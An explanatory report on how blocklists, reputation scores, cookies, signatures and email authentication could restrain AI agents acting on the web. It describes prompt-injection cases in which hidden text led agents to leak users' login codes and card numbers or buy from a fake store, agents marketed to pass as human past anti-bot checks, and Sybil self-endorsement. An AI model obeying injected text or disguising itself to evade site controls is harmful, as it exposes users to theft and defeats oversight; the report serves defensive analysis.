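# Using Existing Internet Trust Systems to Police AI Agents

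## What internet trust systems check, and what an AI agent changes

Websites, mail providers and browsers use internet trust systems to decide which strangers to deal with. Some of these systems are lists, such as lists of addresses that have sent spam or sites that spread malware. Others are tests, such as the CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. A certificate lets a browser check that it has reached a bank's real site, and a site's robots.txt file lists the pages that automated visitors should not visit. Engineers began building these tools in the 1990s for a web whose visitors were people using browsers or fairly simple programs, such as search engine crawlers and spammers' scripts.

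An AI agent is software driven by a language model that pursues a goal by taking actions such as browsing, sending messages or buying. It acts for a user, the person or organisation that set the goal. An operator, usually a company such as OpenAI or Meta, runs the agent or the platform under it. The site is the website or online service that receives the agent's requests. How far existing trust systems can restrain agents depends largely on the information that reaches the site, which is surprisingly limited.

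### One request, from user to site

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a water filter for no more than $30. That instruction is the only record of what the user permitted, and it stays on the operator's platform, so the site selling the filter never receives it.

On the platform, the language model works with ordinary code called the harness. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the harness gives the model the current page as text or a screenshot, the model outputs an action, such as a click on a numbered element, and the harness performs that action in a browser. The browser then sends an ordinary web request, while the model's reasons for the click stay on the platform.

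An agent's traffic looks different to a site depending on where its browser runs. Muse, the personal agent Meta launched in September 2026, has its own virtual machine in the cloud. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in a sample of Muse traffic from the bot-detection company DataDome, 99.3% of requests came from cloud and content-delivery networks, so they look like data-centre traffic to a site. Other agents, such as Perplexity's Comet browser and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome, work inside a browser on the user's own machine, often in accounts where the user has already logged in. Their requests come from an ordinary home or office connection.

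The site has a few clues about the client. One is the IP address, which identifies the network connection that receives the site's reply. A client that wants a reply cannot invent an address, but it can rent another, and many unrelated customers may share one. Another clue is the user-agent string, a line of text in which the client gives its name and version, such as Chrome on Windows. The client can give a false one. According to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which draws on data from the network company Cloudflare, 78.6% of bot traffic in June 2026 carried Chrome's name, compared with 68.3% among human visitors.

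A cookie is a small piece of data that a site gives a browser, which sends it back with each later request. Shops use cookies to keep customers logged in. An agent that works in the user's session sends the user's cookie, so the agent's requests appear in the shop's log as the customer's. A few agents also attach a digital signature, which is useful only if the site can connect it to a name.

On the internet that name is usually a domain name, such as example.com. People can read it, and a worldwide directory, the domain name system, translates it into an IP address. A company or person rents the name from a registrar, usually for a few dollars a year, and only one party holds it at a time. Signing uses two mathematically linked keys, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that the signer publishes. The signer uses the private key to sign a message, and anyone with the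 public key can check that the holder of the private key signed it and that nobody has altered it since. The check does not reveal who the holder is, but if an operator publishes its public key under its domain name, a site can tie the request to that name.

### Identification, authorisation and reputation

People easily confuse three things that a site might want to know about the order for the water filter. Identification establishes which party sent the request, such as Meta's platform. Authorisation establishes what that party may do and who gave permission, for example that this user allowed a purchase of up to $30. Reputation is a record of past conduct that a site uses to decide how to treat a party now, such as how seldom orders from this platform have ended in a dispute with the card company. A valid signature establishes which party sent the request, but not what the user authorised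 or how the platform has behaved in the past.

Online shops have long treated a login cookie both as evidence of who the customer is and as permission for anything the account can do. This was reasonable while customers did the clicking themselves. When an agent does the clicking, the cookie still identifies the account, but it no longer shows that the customer wanted a particular item at a particular price.

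Reputation systems are vulnerable because a record needs a stable identity to attach to. In a Sybil attack, one party creates many false identities to gain influence or escape limits. In whitewashing, a party abandons an identity with a bad record and returns under a new one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites a fraudster who took more than $10 million in royalties from the music service Spotify by generating songs automatically and streaming them through fake accounts. That fraud didn't require language-model agents, but agents make it easier to keep many fake accounts plausibly active.

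Prompt injection is a problem even when a site knows who it is dealing with. An attacker places text where an agent will read it, such as in a product review or an email, and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. Iqbal reports that hidden instructions in Reddit posts and comments led deployed agents to leak users' one-time login codes and credit card numbers. Sites have long stripped hostile code out of comments before browsers can run it, but an injected instruction is plain language, so it passes the filter. Success rates vary considerably with the agent and its defences, but OpenAI has conceded that the problem is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

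A successful injection produces a hijacked agent, which has a valid identity and permissions but follows an attacker's instructions. Its request reaches the site from the usual address, with the right cookie and, if the agent signs its requests, a valid signature.

Browsers have also relied on a person being present. They open pop-ups only after a click, ask before a site may use the camera, and show the site's address at the top of the window so that the user might notice a fake. Iqbal points out that these checks depend on a user performing each action and looking at each page. Researchers asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch from a counterfeit Walmart store. A careful shopper might have checked the address bar, but in some runs the agent filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase within seconds, without asking for confirmation.

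### How much of the traffic comes from agents

Bots make up a much smaller share of web traffic than headlines suggest. They made 35.5% of all web requests in Cloudflare's latest quarterly figures, for July to September 2026, up from 30.1% a year earlier, according to TechnologyChecker. In June, Cloudflare's chief executive announced that bots had overtaken people, with roughly 58% of requests, as reported in The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*. The 58% covers only requests to web content, and a person's browser fetches many images and scripts along with each page, which probably explains most of the gap. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* puts the bot share at more than 53% for 2025, but Imperva is a security firm, and TechnologyChecker notes that its figures describe the sites it defends, where bots concentrate.

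All these figures cover every kind of bot, including search crawlers and scrapers, and they don't measure the number of visitors. In IBM's *The web's top user?*, research engineer Sandi Besen notes that a single question to a research agent may set off about 20 searches.

Agents that take actions generate far less traffic, but it is rising fast. HUMAN Security, another bot-detection company, put them at 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in December 2025, when crawlers that gather training data made up 74%, as the trade site PPC Land reported. DataDome counted 58.2 million requests from browser-driven agents in September 2026, nearly five times August's total, and nearly 25 billion requests from all AI bots in the same quarter. Rijo (2026) reports in *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* that HUMAN measured 2.6 times as much agent traffic in October as in September, and that Meta and OpenAI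 together sent 89% of October's traffic. These companies sell bot detection, and they can count only the agents they recognise, so an agent that passes for a person is counted as human.

Most of the agent traffic they do recognise is browsing rather than buying. In October, 85% of agent requests went to product and search pages and 1.9% reached a checkout. Agents made under 1% of transactions over the Black Friday weekend, according to International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026). But Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which uses data from the company's own merchant network, shows 197 times as many agent orders as in the 2025 season.

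The case for urgency therefore rests more on where the requests land and how few sites are ready for them than on their volume. In DataDome's sample, 8.9% of Muse's requests went to login, payment, account-creation, cart or form pages, where a mistake can cost somebody money. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports a test in which 65.3% of 21,491 sites let through all ten of DataDome's automated visitors. DataDome sells bot protection, so the figure calls for some caution, but even if the true share were half that, about a third of sites would let all ten through.

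### What 30 agents disclose about themselves

A site's ability to detect an agent depends mostly on what the agent's operator chooses to reveal. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. It draws on public documents, demos and correspondence with developers, and did not test how the agents behave.

Seven of the 30 agents have stable, published user-agent strings and IP address ranges that sites can check requests against. Six present themselves as ordinary Chrome traffic and connect from the user's own machine or from residential addresses. One, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signs its requests, and sites can verify the signature with a public key. Together, these groups include at most 14 of the 30 agents. For 21 of the 30, the researchers found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI.

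Some of the resemblance to Chrome is probably a by-product, since an agent that works inside a user's Chrome will send Chrome's string unless somebody changes it. The resemblance can also be a selling point, and Staufer and colleagues note that the company Browser Use markets its agent as able to get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human". Sites sometimes object, as when Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent.

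The index gives each product equal weight, so it is a poor guide to traffic. It also predates Muse, which by October 2026 sent 59% of the agent requests in HUMAN's data. To recognise most of the visible agent traffic, a site would now need only two companies to cooperate, though the remaining traffic would include the agents whose makers least want them to be recognised.

### The case for infrastructure outside the model

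Chan and colleagues argue that making the agents themselves well behaved cannot be enough to avoid these problems. Most AI safety research works on the system itself, for instance by training a model to follow its user's goals or to resist manipulation. Even if that training works, a shop that deals with the agent has no assurance that a person will be held responsible if a user orders something illegal through it, and no way to recover its losses. Accountability is an arrangement between the user, the shop and the law, so no change to the model can create it.

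They compare the problem to road safety, where driver training helps but roads also need traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras. They use "agent infrastructure" to mean the corresponding technical systems and shared protocols outside the agent, and they give it three functions. Attribution ties actions and other information to particular agents, users or other parties. Interaction covers ways to shape how agents deal with others, such as a separate channel for agent traffic on an existing service. Response means detecting and repairing harm, for example through incident reports or a way to undo an agent's actions.

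They argue that extending existing tools could provide a good part of this. A protocol that ties an agent to its user could build on OpenID, a standard that lets people log in to one site with an account from another. Certificates could show that an agent has certain safeguards, and other parties could refuse to deal with agents that lack them, much as browsers flag sites that do not use HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic. An intermediary could keep the link to a legal identity private and release the name only when there is cause, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

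Chan and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to collect the identity data, that thieves may steal it, and that less anonymity can deter whistleblowers. They also observe that many existing logins lead only to a pseudonym, and that nothing comparable exists for dealings between agents.

The claim that training alone cannot provide accountability seems hard to dispute, but whether existing tools can be adapted to provide it is much less certain, because the paper is a research agenda and tests none of them. The paper uses licence plates as its analogy for identity, but plates work because a state keeps the register and the police stop cars without them, and the web has no equivalent of either. Prompt injection is a further problem, because even correctly tracing a hijacked agent to its user only identifies the victim of the attack.

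Iqbal also wants the checks outside the model, because a web page can manipulate a model but not ordinary code. But these checks run on the user's side, and a site cannot detect whether a visitor uses them.

### Five questions for any trust system

The strengths and gaps of a particular system show up fairly quickly under five questions.

1. Can the system recognise the party again, and what does a new identity cost that party? A bad record deters only someone who would lose by abandoning the name. A fresh IP address costs very little, while a verified legal identity is hard to replace.

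2. Can the system see the harmful act? The shop receives an order for a water filter. It does not receive the text on some other page that told the agent to place the order.

3. Can it tell harmful acts from permitted ones? The same purchase is a service if the user asked for it and a theft if an attacker did, and the two requests may be identical to the last byte.

4. Does the penalty fall on the party responsible? A site that blocks an operator's addresses shuts out every customer of that operator, and one that closes the user's account may be punishing the person whose agent somebody else hijacked.

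5. Does it come before the harm is done? A bank can often reverse a card payment. Nobody can recall a login code once an attacker has read it, and an agent can give one away in seconds.

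## Blocklists and reputation scores

Mail providers have used blocklists since the late 1990s to reject mail from senders with a history of spam. A blocklist is about the simplest reputation system possible, because an IP address is either listed or not. Browsers use similar lists of dangerous websites.

### How a DNS blocklist works

Most mail blocklists run on the domain name system (DNS), because every mail server can already query it and the answers are small and arrive quickly. Suppose a machine at 203.0.113.7 connects to a mail server and tries to deliver a message. The server reverses the four numbers of the address, appends the name of the blocklist, and looks up the result as an ordinary domain name.

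```
Connecting address:   203.0.113.7
DNS query:            7.113.0.203.blocklist.example
Answer if listed:     127.0.0.2
Answer if unlisted:   no such name
```

The numbers are reversed because a domain name has its most general part last, while an IP address has it first. The answer is a code in the form of an IP address. Internet standards reserve addresses that begin with 127 for a computer's traffic with itself, so nobody will mistake the code for a real machine's address. At Spamhaus, the best-known list operator, 127.0.0.2 means that its researchers have linked the address to spam, and 127.0.0.4 means that a machine there appears to be infected. The code 127.0.0.10 marks an address that the internet provider does not expect to send mail directly, such as a home connection. The mail provider decides how to respond to each code, and it can refuse the message before the text arrives.

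Much of the evidence behind blocklists comes from spam traps, which are email addresses that no person uses, so any mail they receive is almost certainly unsolicited. Software can list a sending address within minutes, while researchers investigate the larger spam operations by hand. The owner of an infected computer can usually clean it and request removal through a web form, and many automatic listings expire once the spam stops. If an address is tied to a known spam operation, Spamhaus expects the request to come from the internet provider responsible for the network. List operators have no official authority. They have influence because mail providers choose to use their lists, and providers stop using a list that has too many mistakes.

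This method was well suited to spam. Spammers have to send enormous volumes to earn anything, so their addresses soon turn up in the traps, and the harm is in the message itself, which the recipient can read and report. Legitimate mail comes mostly from servers that keep the same address for years. Home computers rarely need to deliver mail directly, so providers could refuse whole ranges of home addresses without losing much legitimate mail. Listings also put pressure on hosting companies to stop spam, because tolerating one spammer risked a listing that affected other customers' mail and led them to complain.

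### Blocking a platform to stop one user

On a cloud platform such as Muse, an IP address no longer identifies one responsible party, because many unrelated users reach a site through the same pool of addresses.

Suppose 50,000 people use one platform's agent to visit a shop in a month, through 200 shared addresses, and one of them uses it to test stolen card numbers. If the shop blocks the address the abuser used, it shuts out about 249 other users, and the abuser's next session will probably come from a different address. To be sure of stopping the abuser, the shop has to block all 200 addresses, which shuts out 49,999 other people. If an honest visitor is worth $1 a month to the shop, the block makes sense only if the abuser costs it about $50,000 a month. Even with 50 abusers among the 50,000, each would have to cost the shop $999 a month.

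When Cloudflare detects a known attack pattern, its best response is often to block everything else from the same source. Cloudflare acknowledges that if the source is an agent platform, this could also block honest users "who just want to order pizza". It has proposed anonymous rate limits as a more precise tool.

Sites have had the same difficulty with VPNs, which also put many people behind one address, and some ask visitors to switch the VPN off. Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that Cloudflare expects this to stop working once most traffic comes through agents. Cloudflare gives no date for that, and agents still make up a small share of traffic, so many sites can block them for now without losing many visitors. But a site that blocks Meta alone would probably lose more than half of its agent traffic. One shop has little leverage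 over a company of that size. A shared blocklist would have more, but only if thousands of sites were willing to turn away customers who use Meta's agents.

### Residential proxies

Abusers who run their own agents have a different advantage, since they can change address whenever a site blocks one. Residential proxy services sell access to home internet connections. Their software runs on people's phones, computers and television boxes, sometimes in a free app and sometimes as malware, and relays customers' traffic so that sites see the household's address. Customers usually pay by the gigabyte and can use a new address for every request. At $4 a gigabyte and half a megabyte per request, each request from a new address costs a fifth of a cent.

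Listing these addresses does little good, because the abuser has usually switched to another by the time one is listed, and the penalty falls on the household. Internet providers also reassign addresses, and mobile networks put many customers behind the same one, so a site may turn away people who have no connection to the proxy. Mail providers could refuse all home addresses, but a shop can't because its customers connect from them.

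### Acting against one account

A site can also attach the record to the customer's account. Lee argues in *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection* that attackers change IP addresses easily but find it much harder to keep producing credible new accounts. The announcement introduced the Hashed User ID, which identifies each account on a site. When somebody logs in, Cloudflare runs the username through a hash function, which turns it into a string of characters that is hard to reverse. A username always produces the same string at one site but different strings at other sites, and Cloudflare does not store the username. The site can then see, for example, that one account has logged in from several countries in a day, and block that account whatever IP address its requests come from.

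Cloudflare first offered the Hashed User ID as a general defence against account fraud. In November 2026, Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* argued more broadly that agents hide users from sites. Rijo reports that Cloudflare's customers can now use the ID to act against one abusive account behind a shared agent. In the example above, the shop would block the account testing stolen cards, and the other 49,999 users could keep shopping.

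This only works if the abuser logs in, because there is no username to hash before then. Most agent requests go to product and search pages, which usually need no login, so the identifier doesn't help against an agent that only copies prices. According to Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection*, the feature is also optional, still in early access, and open only to companies with Cloudflare's enterprise bot-management service. It covers the login and sign-up pages that Cloudflare's software detects, and site owners have to check that these are labelled correctly.

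New accounts also have to be hard to get. Lee describes site owners who gain 1,000 users in a month and find that more than half are fake accounts, used for a free trial and then abandoned. Cloudflare therefore combines the identifier with checks for throwaway email services and random-looking addresses. These checks should stop careless fraudsters, but an agent can presumably register a plausible name with an ordinary mail provider.

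The identifier differs from site to site to protect privacy, so other shops don't learn when one shop bans an account, whereas everyone who uses a DNS blocklist can see what it lists. The owner of a banned account may also be innocent. Lee reports that 41% of logins across Cloudflare's network used credentials that had leaked in a data breach. Many of those logins probably came from the real customers, but anyone with the leaked data could log in the same way. Cloudflare's *Follow the thread* (2026) describes a dashboard that the company added in October to help staff investigate an account's activity as well as block the account.

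### From lists to scores

A ban is a harsh response to one bad order from a customer with nine good ones, while a score can take the whole record into account. Cloudflare has begun to do something similar with the crawlers it verifies. *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) describes the company's continuous checks on whether those bots respect sites' rules.

A common formula for such a record is the Beta score, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed in 2002:

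score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

An agent's score is its number of good reports plus 1, divided by its total number of reports plus 2. An agent with 8 good reports and 2 bad ones scores 9/12, or 0.75, and a newcomer with no reports scores 1/2, or 0.5. The formula assumes that each job goes well with some fixed but unknown probability. It starts by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates the estimate with each report. The result is a Beta distribution, and the score is its average. The added 1 and 2 keep a single report from counting too much, so a newcomer with one good report scores 0.67 instead of 1.

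The score doesn't show how much evidence supports it. An agent with one good report and an agent with 200 good reports and 100 bad ones both score 0.67. The standard deviation of the distribution, which measures the remaining uncertainty, is 0.24 for the first agent and only 0.03 for the second. A site that uses these scores should therefore look at both the score and the standard deviation.

### When whitewashing pays

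Under the Beta formula, a new name scores higher than the old one as soon as an agent has more bad reports than good ones. The agent with 8 good and 2 bad reports could cheat six customers before its score fell to a newcomer's 0.5. Cheating a seventh would lower its score to 0.47, and it would then do better under a new name. An agent with 2 good and 8 bad reports scores 0.25 and would need six more good reports to get back to 0.5. That agent benefits from whitewashing whenever getting a new name is less of a burden than doing six honest jobs.

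A site can reduce the temptation by giving newcomers a lower score. If it changes the formula to (good + 1) / (good + bad + 5), a newcomer starts at 0.2, and an agent gains from whitewashing only if it has more than four bad reports for every good one. But an honest newcomer then needs three good reports to reach the 0.5 it would have started with under the old formula, and it has to find three customers willing to deal with an agent whose score is so low.

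Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) that some burden of this kind is unavoidable. They modelled a population whose members meet repeatedly, can gain in the short run by cheating each other, and can change names for free. If everybody fully trusted newcomers, a cheat could start again under a new name after every offence. Cooperation survives if newcomers have to "pay their dues" by accepting worse treatment until they have built a record, and Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does substantially better. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) applies the same reasoning to open networks in which an identity is a cryptographic key and costs essentially nothing.

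Friedman and Resnick considered two solutions, an entry fee and a name that each person can obtain only once. Both need an institution to collect the fee or check who already has a name. Without such an institution, distrust of new names would mainly hurt small developers. A new agent from Meta benefits from the company's reputation, but a new agent from an unknown firm looks the same as a fraudster using a new name.

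### Sybil attacks on scores

A whitewasher uses one false identity after another, while a Sybil attacker uses many at once. Fifty fake good reports would raise the score of the agent with 2 good and 8 bad reports from 0.25 to 0.85.

John Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that a network of strangers can't realistically stop one party from posing as many without a central authority that vouches for identities. A computer on such a network receives only messages from the others. It can test whether two names belong to separate machines by giving both, at the same moment, a task that takes a whole machine's capacity. But somebody with ten machines can still pass as ten parties, and if the names take the test at different times, one machine can pass for any number of them. Members could vouch for newcomers instead, but once an attacker has enough accepted names, he can use them to vouch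 for the rest of his fake ones.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that registers many identities to endorse itself. Another agent, which is vetting possible business partners, accepts the endorsements, and they drown out any real warning. The proposed remedy is to bind every agent to a human principal, so that a hundred endorsements from one person's agents are not counted as a hundred opinions. That would probably work, but it brings back Douceur's central authority, because somebody has to check who the principals are.

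### Cairn, a reputation service for agents

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) presents Cairn, a working service through which agents share their experience. Before an agent uses a data source, a tool or another agent, it can look up that party's score, and afterwards it can submit a rating from 0 to 1. Cairn's ratings cover the parties that agents use, so a shop that wanted to check the agents visiting it would need other shops to submit reports about them.

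Cairn starts with the Beta score but gives recent ratings more weight, halving the weight of each rating every three days. It also moves scores with little evidence towards 0.5. To do this it calculates a confidence value, c = n / (n + 3), where n is the total remaining weight of the ratings, and then publishes

score = c × (Beta score) + (1 − c) × 0.5

If the agent with 8 good and 2 bad reports received them all today, n is 10, the confidence is 0.77 and the published score is 0.69. After nine days without new ratings, the reports have an eighth of their original weight, the confidence is 0.29 and the score is 0.53. Cairn excludes parties with a confidence below 0.3 from its recommendations, so it would no longer recommend this agent.

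The decay keeps scores current, but it also lets a bad agent recover by doing nothing. Ten bad reports today produce a score of 0.18. After nine idle days, the score rises to 0.44, and the agent doesn't have to change its name.

Chard and colleagues tested Cairn's scoring in simulations, averaging results over 100 runs, with agents that gave wrong answers, slandered others, colluded, or turned bad after a good start. For agents that succeeded only part of the time, the final scores were within 0.017 of the true success rate on average. Cairn also caught 95% of the agents that began well and then failed. Slander did almost no damage while the slanderers were a minority, but as they approached half of the raters, Cairn flagged nearly all of the honest agents. Detection of collusion also collapsed once the colluders were no longer a minority.

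The results also depended on how agents used the scores. Cairn's success at identifying persistent liars was measured by its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The F1 score was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they chose in proportion to partners' scores. It fell to 0.07 when agents dealt only with partners whose scores were above a fixed threshold, because agents then avoided the suspected liars and stopped producing the ratings that would have confirmed the suspicion. This is a problem for sites, because the obvious way to use a score is to block agents that fall below a threshold.

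None of the simulated agents changed its name, and a Sybil attack would remove the honest majority. Chard and colleagues accept that Sybil attacks remain a fundamental threat. Submitting ratings to Cairn requires a key from the service, so Cairn's resistance to Sybil attacks depends heavily on how hard it is for one party to get many keys.

They also had a language model rate three comments from each of 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. About 10% of the agents had poor average ratings, mostly because of low effort or self-promotion, and the model flagged 18 attempts at prompt injection. The ratings had almost no correlation with karma, the platform's measure of standing (r = 0.02). Popularity therefore seems a poor substitute for a record of conduct, at least by the model's ratings.

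Warnings were harder to find than recommendations in Cairn's own database. When Chard and colleagues searched by task, the right tool or data source appeared in the top five results 34% of the time if its reviews were mostly negative, compared with 72% for other tools and sources. An agent therefore shouldn't treat a search that finds no complaints as proof that none exist.

### ERC-8004 and its ratings

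ERC-8004 is a standard for a public record of agents that no single company controls. It launched in January 2026 and runs on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together. An identity registry gives each agent a numbered token that can point to a file describing the agent and its services. A reputation registry holds feedback from clients. The design also has a validation registry for independent checks of an agent's work, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no deployment of it on the main networks by mid-May. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) omits the validation registry for lack of meaningful data.

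Clients leave feedback from a blockchain account, which anyone can create. They submit a number and can add two labels, such as "uptime" or "quality", and a link to a file with details, including proof that they paid the agent. The registry accepts ratings from any account except those of the agent's registered owner or operator. Clients can revoke a rating, but it remains visible.

An earlier draft of Ethereum's specification limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required the agent to authorise a client before that client could rate it. The version that Xiong and colleagues studied has neither restriction. According to the earlier draft, Sybil attacks would still be possible under its rules, and judging reviewers would be left to outside services that were expected to emerge.

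Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. The table shows some of their findings. The last column is the share of rated agents that have no ratings left after ratings from suspected Sybil accounts are removed.

| Blockchain | Registered agents | With a valid file and a declared service | Ratings | Reviewers flagged as Sybils | Rated agents left with no ratings |
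|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 3% | 3,058 | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 4% | 29,444 | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | 50,985 | 15% | 122,798 | 90.6% | 86.8% |

To find Sybils, the researchers traced the account that first sent money to each reviewer and grouped reviewers with a common source. This evidence is indirect because one company may fund accounts for many unrelated customers, so the true shares may be lower. But the largest groups also rated many agents in turn with the same scores and labels, which looks much more like software than like customers. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 reviewers wrote all 29,444 ratings. On every chain, at least 98.7% of ratings had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task.

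The numbers are hard to compare even when clients report them honestly. Some clients used the label "review" for a score out of 5 and others for a score out of 100, and hundreds of entries on Base record an agent's revenue. The registry's built-in summary is a plain average of whatever ratings the caller selects.

This makes the averages easy to manipulate. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero. Capping ratings at 100 would prevent this, but one more perfect rating would still lift the median agent above 90. Submitting a rating on Base costs about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent there had received $0.70 in payments.

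It is less clear that the fake ratings have fooled anyone. Among agents that still had ratings after the fakes were removed, the median score fell by 11 points on Ethereum, as expected if the fakes were meant to promote agents, but rose by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues did not investigate whether anyone lost money because of the fake ratings. They recommend that the registry tie each rating to a real transaction, use a median or similar average that resists extreme values, and limit the influence of accounts that share a funding source.

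*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) goes further and derives ratings entirely from payments. A provider's rating depends on whether chains of past payments connect it to parties that the buyer already trusts. One method treats each payment as a pipe of limited width between a buyer and a provider, and measures the maximum flow. An attacker can create a thousand accounts that pay each other, but this does not widen the pipes that join them to the honest part of the network.

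They tested the methods against simulated attackers, using records of 66 million agent transactions. Manipulating the ratings cost 20% of the total spending of the 813 buyers in the test, and it was about 23 times harder than with a standard method that relies on similarities between buyers. This is an improvement on a quarter of a cent, but the transactions averaged only about 9 cents, so the sum may still be small. A buyer with no history also has no trusted parties to start from, and a payment shows only that somebody paid, not that the work was good.

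### What a good record does not predict

The Beta score assumes that an agent's chance of doing a job well stays the same. That is roughly true of an established shop, but an operator can replace the language model behind an agent overnight and keep the name. Suppose an agent has 98 good reports and 2 bad ones, which gives it a score of 0.97. If an update then makes it fail half the time, its score falls to 0.75 only after 90 more jobs, 45 of them failures. Cairn's decay would make the score fall faster, but it also discards useful evidence about agents that have not changed.

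If an operator started a new record with every update, it would lose its good reputation by fixing a security flaw, and each version would have to earn trust again. Sites usually can't tell when an agent's model has changed anyway. Under ERC-8004, an agent's owner can also change, because each identity is a transferable token. A fraudster can therefore buy an agent with a good record instead of earning one.

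Hijacking is harder to predict, because the agent's model and owner may not have changed. The agent behaves well except when it reads an attacker's text. If a platform completes a million orders and attackers hijack 100 of them, its Beta score is 0.9999. That score summarizes the platform accurately, but a shop that receives a hijacked order sees the same score as every other shop. The shop may even file a good report, because the sale looks normal until the customer disputes the charge, perhaps weeks later. The bad report then counts against the platform or the customer's account. The attacker never needed an identity in the system, so has no record to damage.

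## Spam filters and email authentication

Blocklists and reputation scores are based on senders' past behaviour, so they miss first offences and hijacked agents with good records. Mail providers therefore also examine each message. A content filter estimates how likely the message is to be spam, and three authentication standards, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, link it to a domain. AI agents affect both filtering and authentication because they read mail as well as write it.

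### How a content filter scores a message

Many content filters derive from a statistical method that the programmer Paul Graham popularised in his 2002 essay *A Plan for Spam*. The filter counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. It then combines the counts for the words in a new message using Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability as evidence comes in, to estimate how likely the message is to be spam.

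Suppose half of past mail was spam. The odds that a new message is spam are then 1 to 1 before the filter looks at its words. The word "refund" appeared in 10% of spam and 0.5% of legitimate mail, so it was 20 times as common in spam. "Thursday" appeared in 1% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail, so it was one-fifth as common in spam.

```
"refund" alone:            1 × 20       = 20 to 1    20/21 = 95% spam
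"refund" and "Thursday":   1 × 20 × 0.2 =  4 to 1     4/5  = 80% spam
```

If the provider sends everything above 90% to the spam folder, the first message goes there and the second reaches the inbox. Multiplying the ratios assumes that words appear independently of each other within each kind of mail. This is false, since words like "credit" and "card" often appear together, but the method works well anyway.

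The example also shows why spammers could get past filters by padding their messages with innocuous words and misspelling suspicious ones. Filters kept up reasonably well because recipients reported the spam that got through, and each report updated the counts. Deleting a missed message took the recipient a few seconds, so providers could let some spam through to avoid losing legitimate mail.

### SPF, DKIM and DMARC

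Email's basic protocol lets a sender put any address in the From line. The three standards make forgery harder by using records that a domain's owner publishes in the domain name system.

Under SPF (Sender Policy Framework), a domain's owner lists the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks whether the connecting IP address is on the list. SPF checks the domain in the address to which undeliverable mail is returned, and most recipients never see that address. DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a digital signature to the message, which the receiving server verifies with a public key from the signing domain's DNS records. Forwarded mail usually fails SPF because the forwarding server is not on the original domain's list, but its DKIM signature usually remains valid.

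DMARC connects these checks to the address the recipient sees. A message passes if SPF or DKIM succeeds for a domain that matches the one in the From line. The domain's owner also publishes a policy asking receivers to deliver failing messages as usual, treat them as suspicious or reject them.

If a fraudster sends mail as bank.example from a server at crook.example, SPF and DKIM can both succeed for crook.example, but that domain doesn't match the one in the From line, so DMARC fails. If the fraudster instead registers bank-refunds.example and sets up the records properly, the mail passes all three checks. Authentication identifies a domain without showing that its owner is honest, but it gives the mail provider a stable name to attach complaints to.

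### Complaint rates and bulk senders

Google's *Email sender guidelines* require SPF or DKIM from everyone who sends mail to Gmail, and SPF, DKIM and DMARC from bulk senders. Marketing mail must also offer one-click unsubscribe. A bulk sender is a domain that sends close to 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts in 24 hours, according to *What are the updated Google bulk sender guidelines and TLS requirements* (2025) by Suped, a vendor of email tools.

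Gmail calculates a daily spam rate from users' reports, and Google tells senders to keep it below 0.1%, or fewer than 10 complaints per 10,000 delivered messages. According to Suped, delivery suffers above 0.1%, and a bulk sender whose rate exceeds 0.3% loses access to Google's help with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven consecutive days. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* says that mail without the required authentication may go to the spam folder or bounce.

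Yahoo announced similar requirements together with Google in October 2023, and enforcement began in February 2024. Microsoft began rejecting non-compliant mail in May 2025, according to the email guide *Best Practices*. The guide's summary of the rules uses the same 5,000-message threshold and 0.3% ceiling.

### Mail written by agents

Authentication works just as well when an agent writes the message. A message that forges a bank's address fails DMARC however convincing its prose is. A fraudster who sends 10,000 messages a day from one new domain will still draw complaints against that domain. Fraudulent mail also usually needs a link, a phone number or a bank account, and providers can recognise those when they recur, even if the surrounding text changes.

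The text itself is a much weaker clue. If an agent writes like an ordinary business correspondent, most of its words are about as common in legitimate mail as in spam, so their ratios are close to 1 and the Bayesian score barely moves from its starting point. Providers also look for many copies of nearly the same message, so that a few reports are enough to mark the whole batch as spam. An agent can write a different message to every recipient, which gives this check much less to match.

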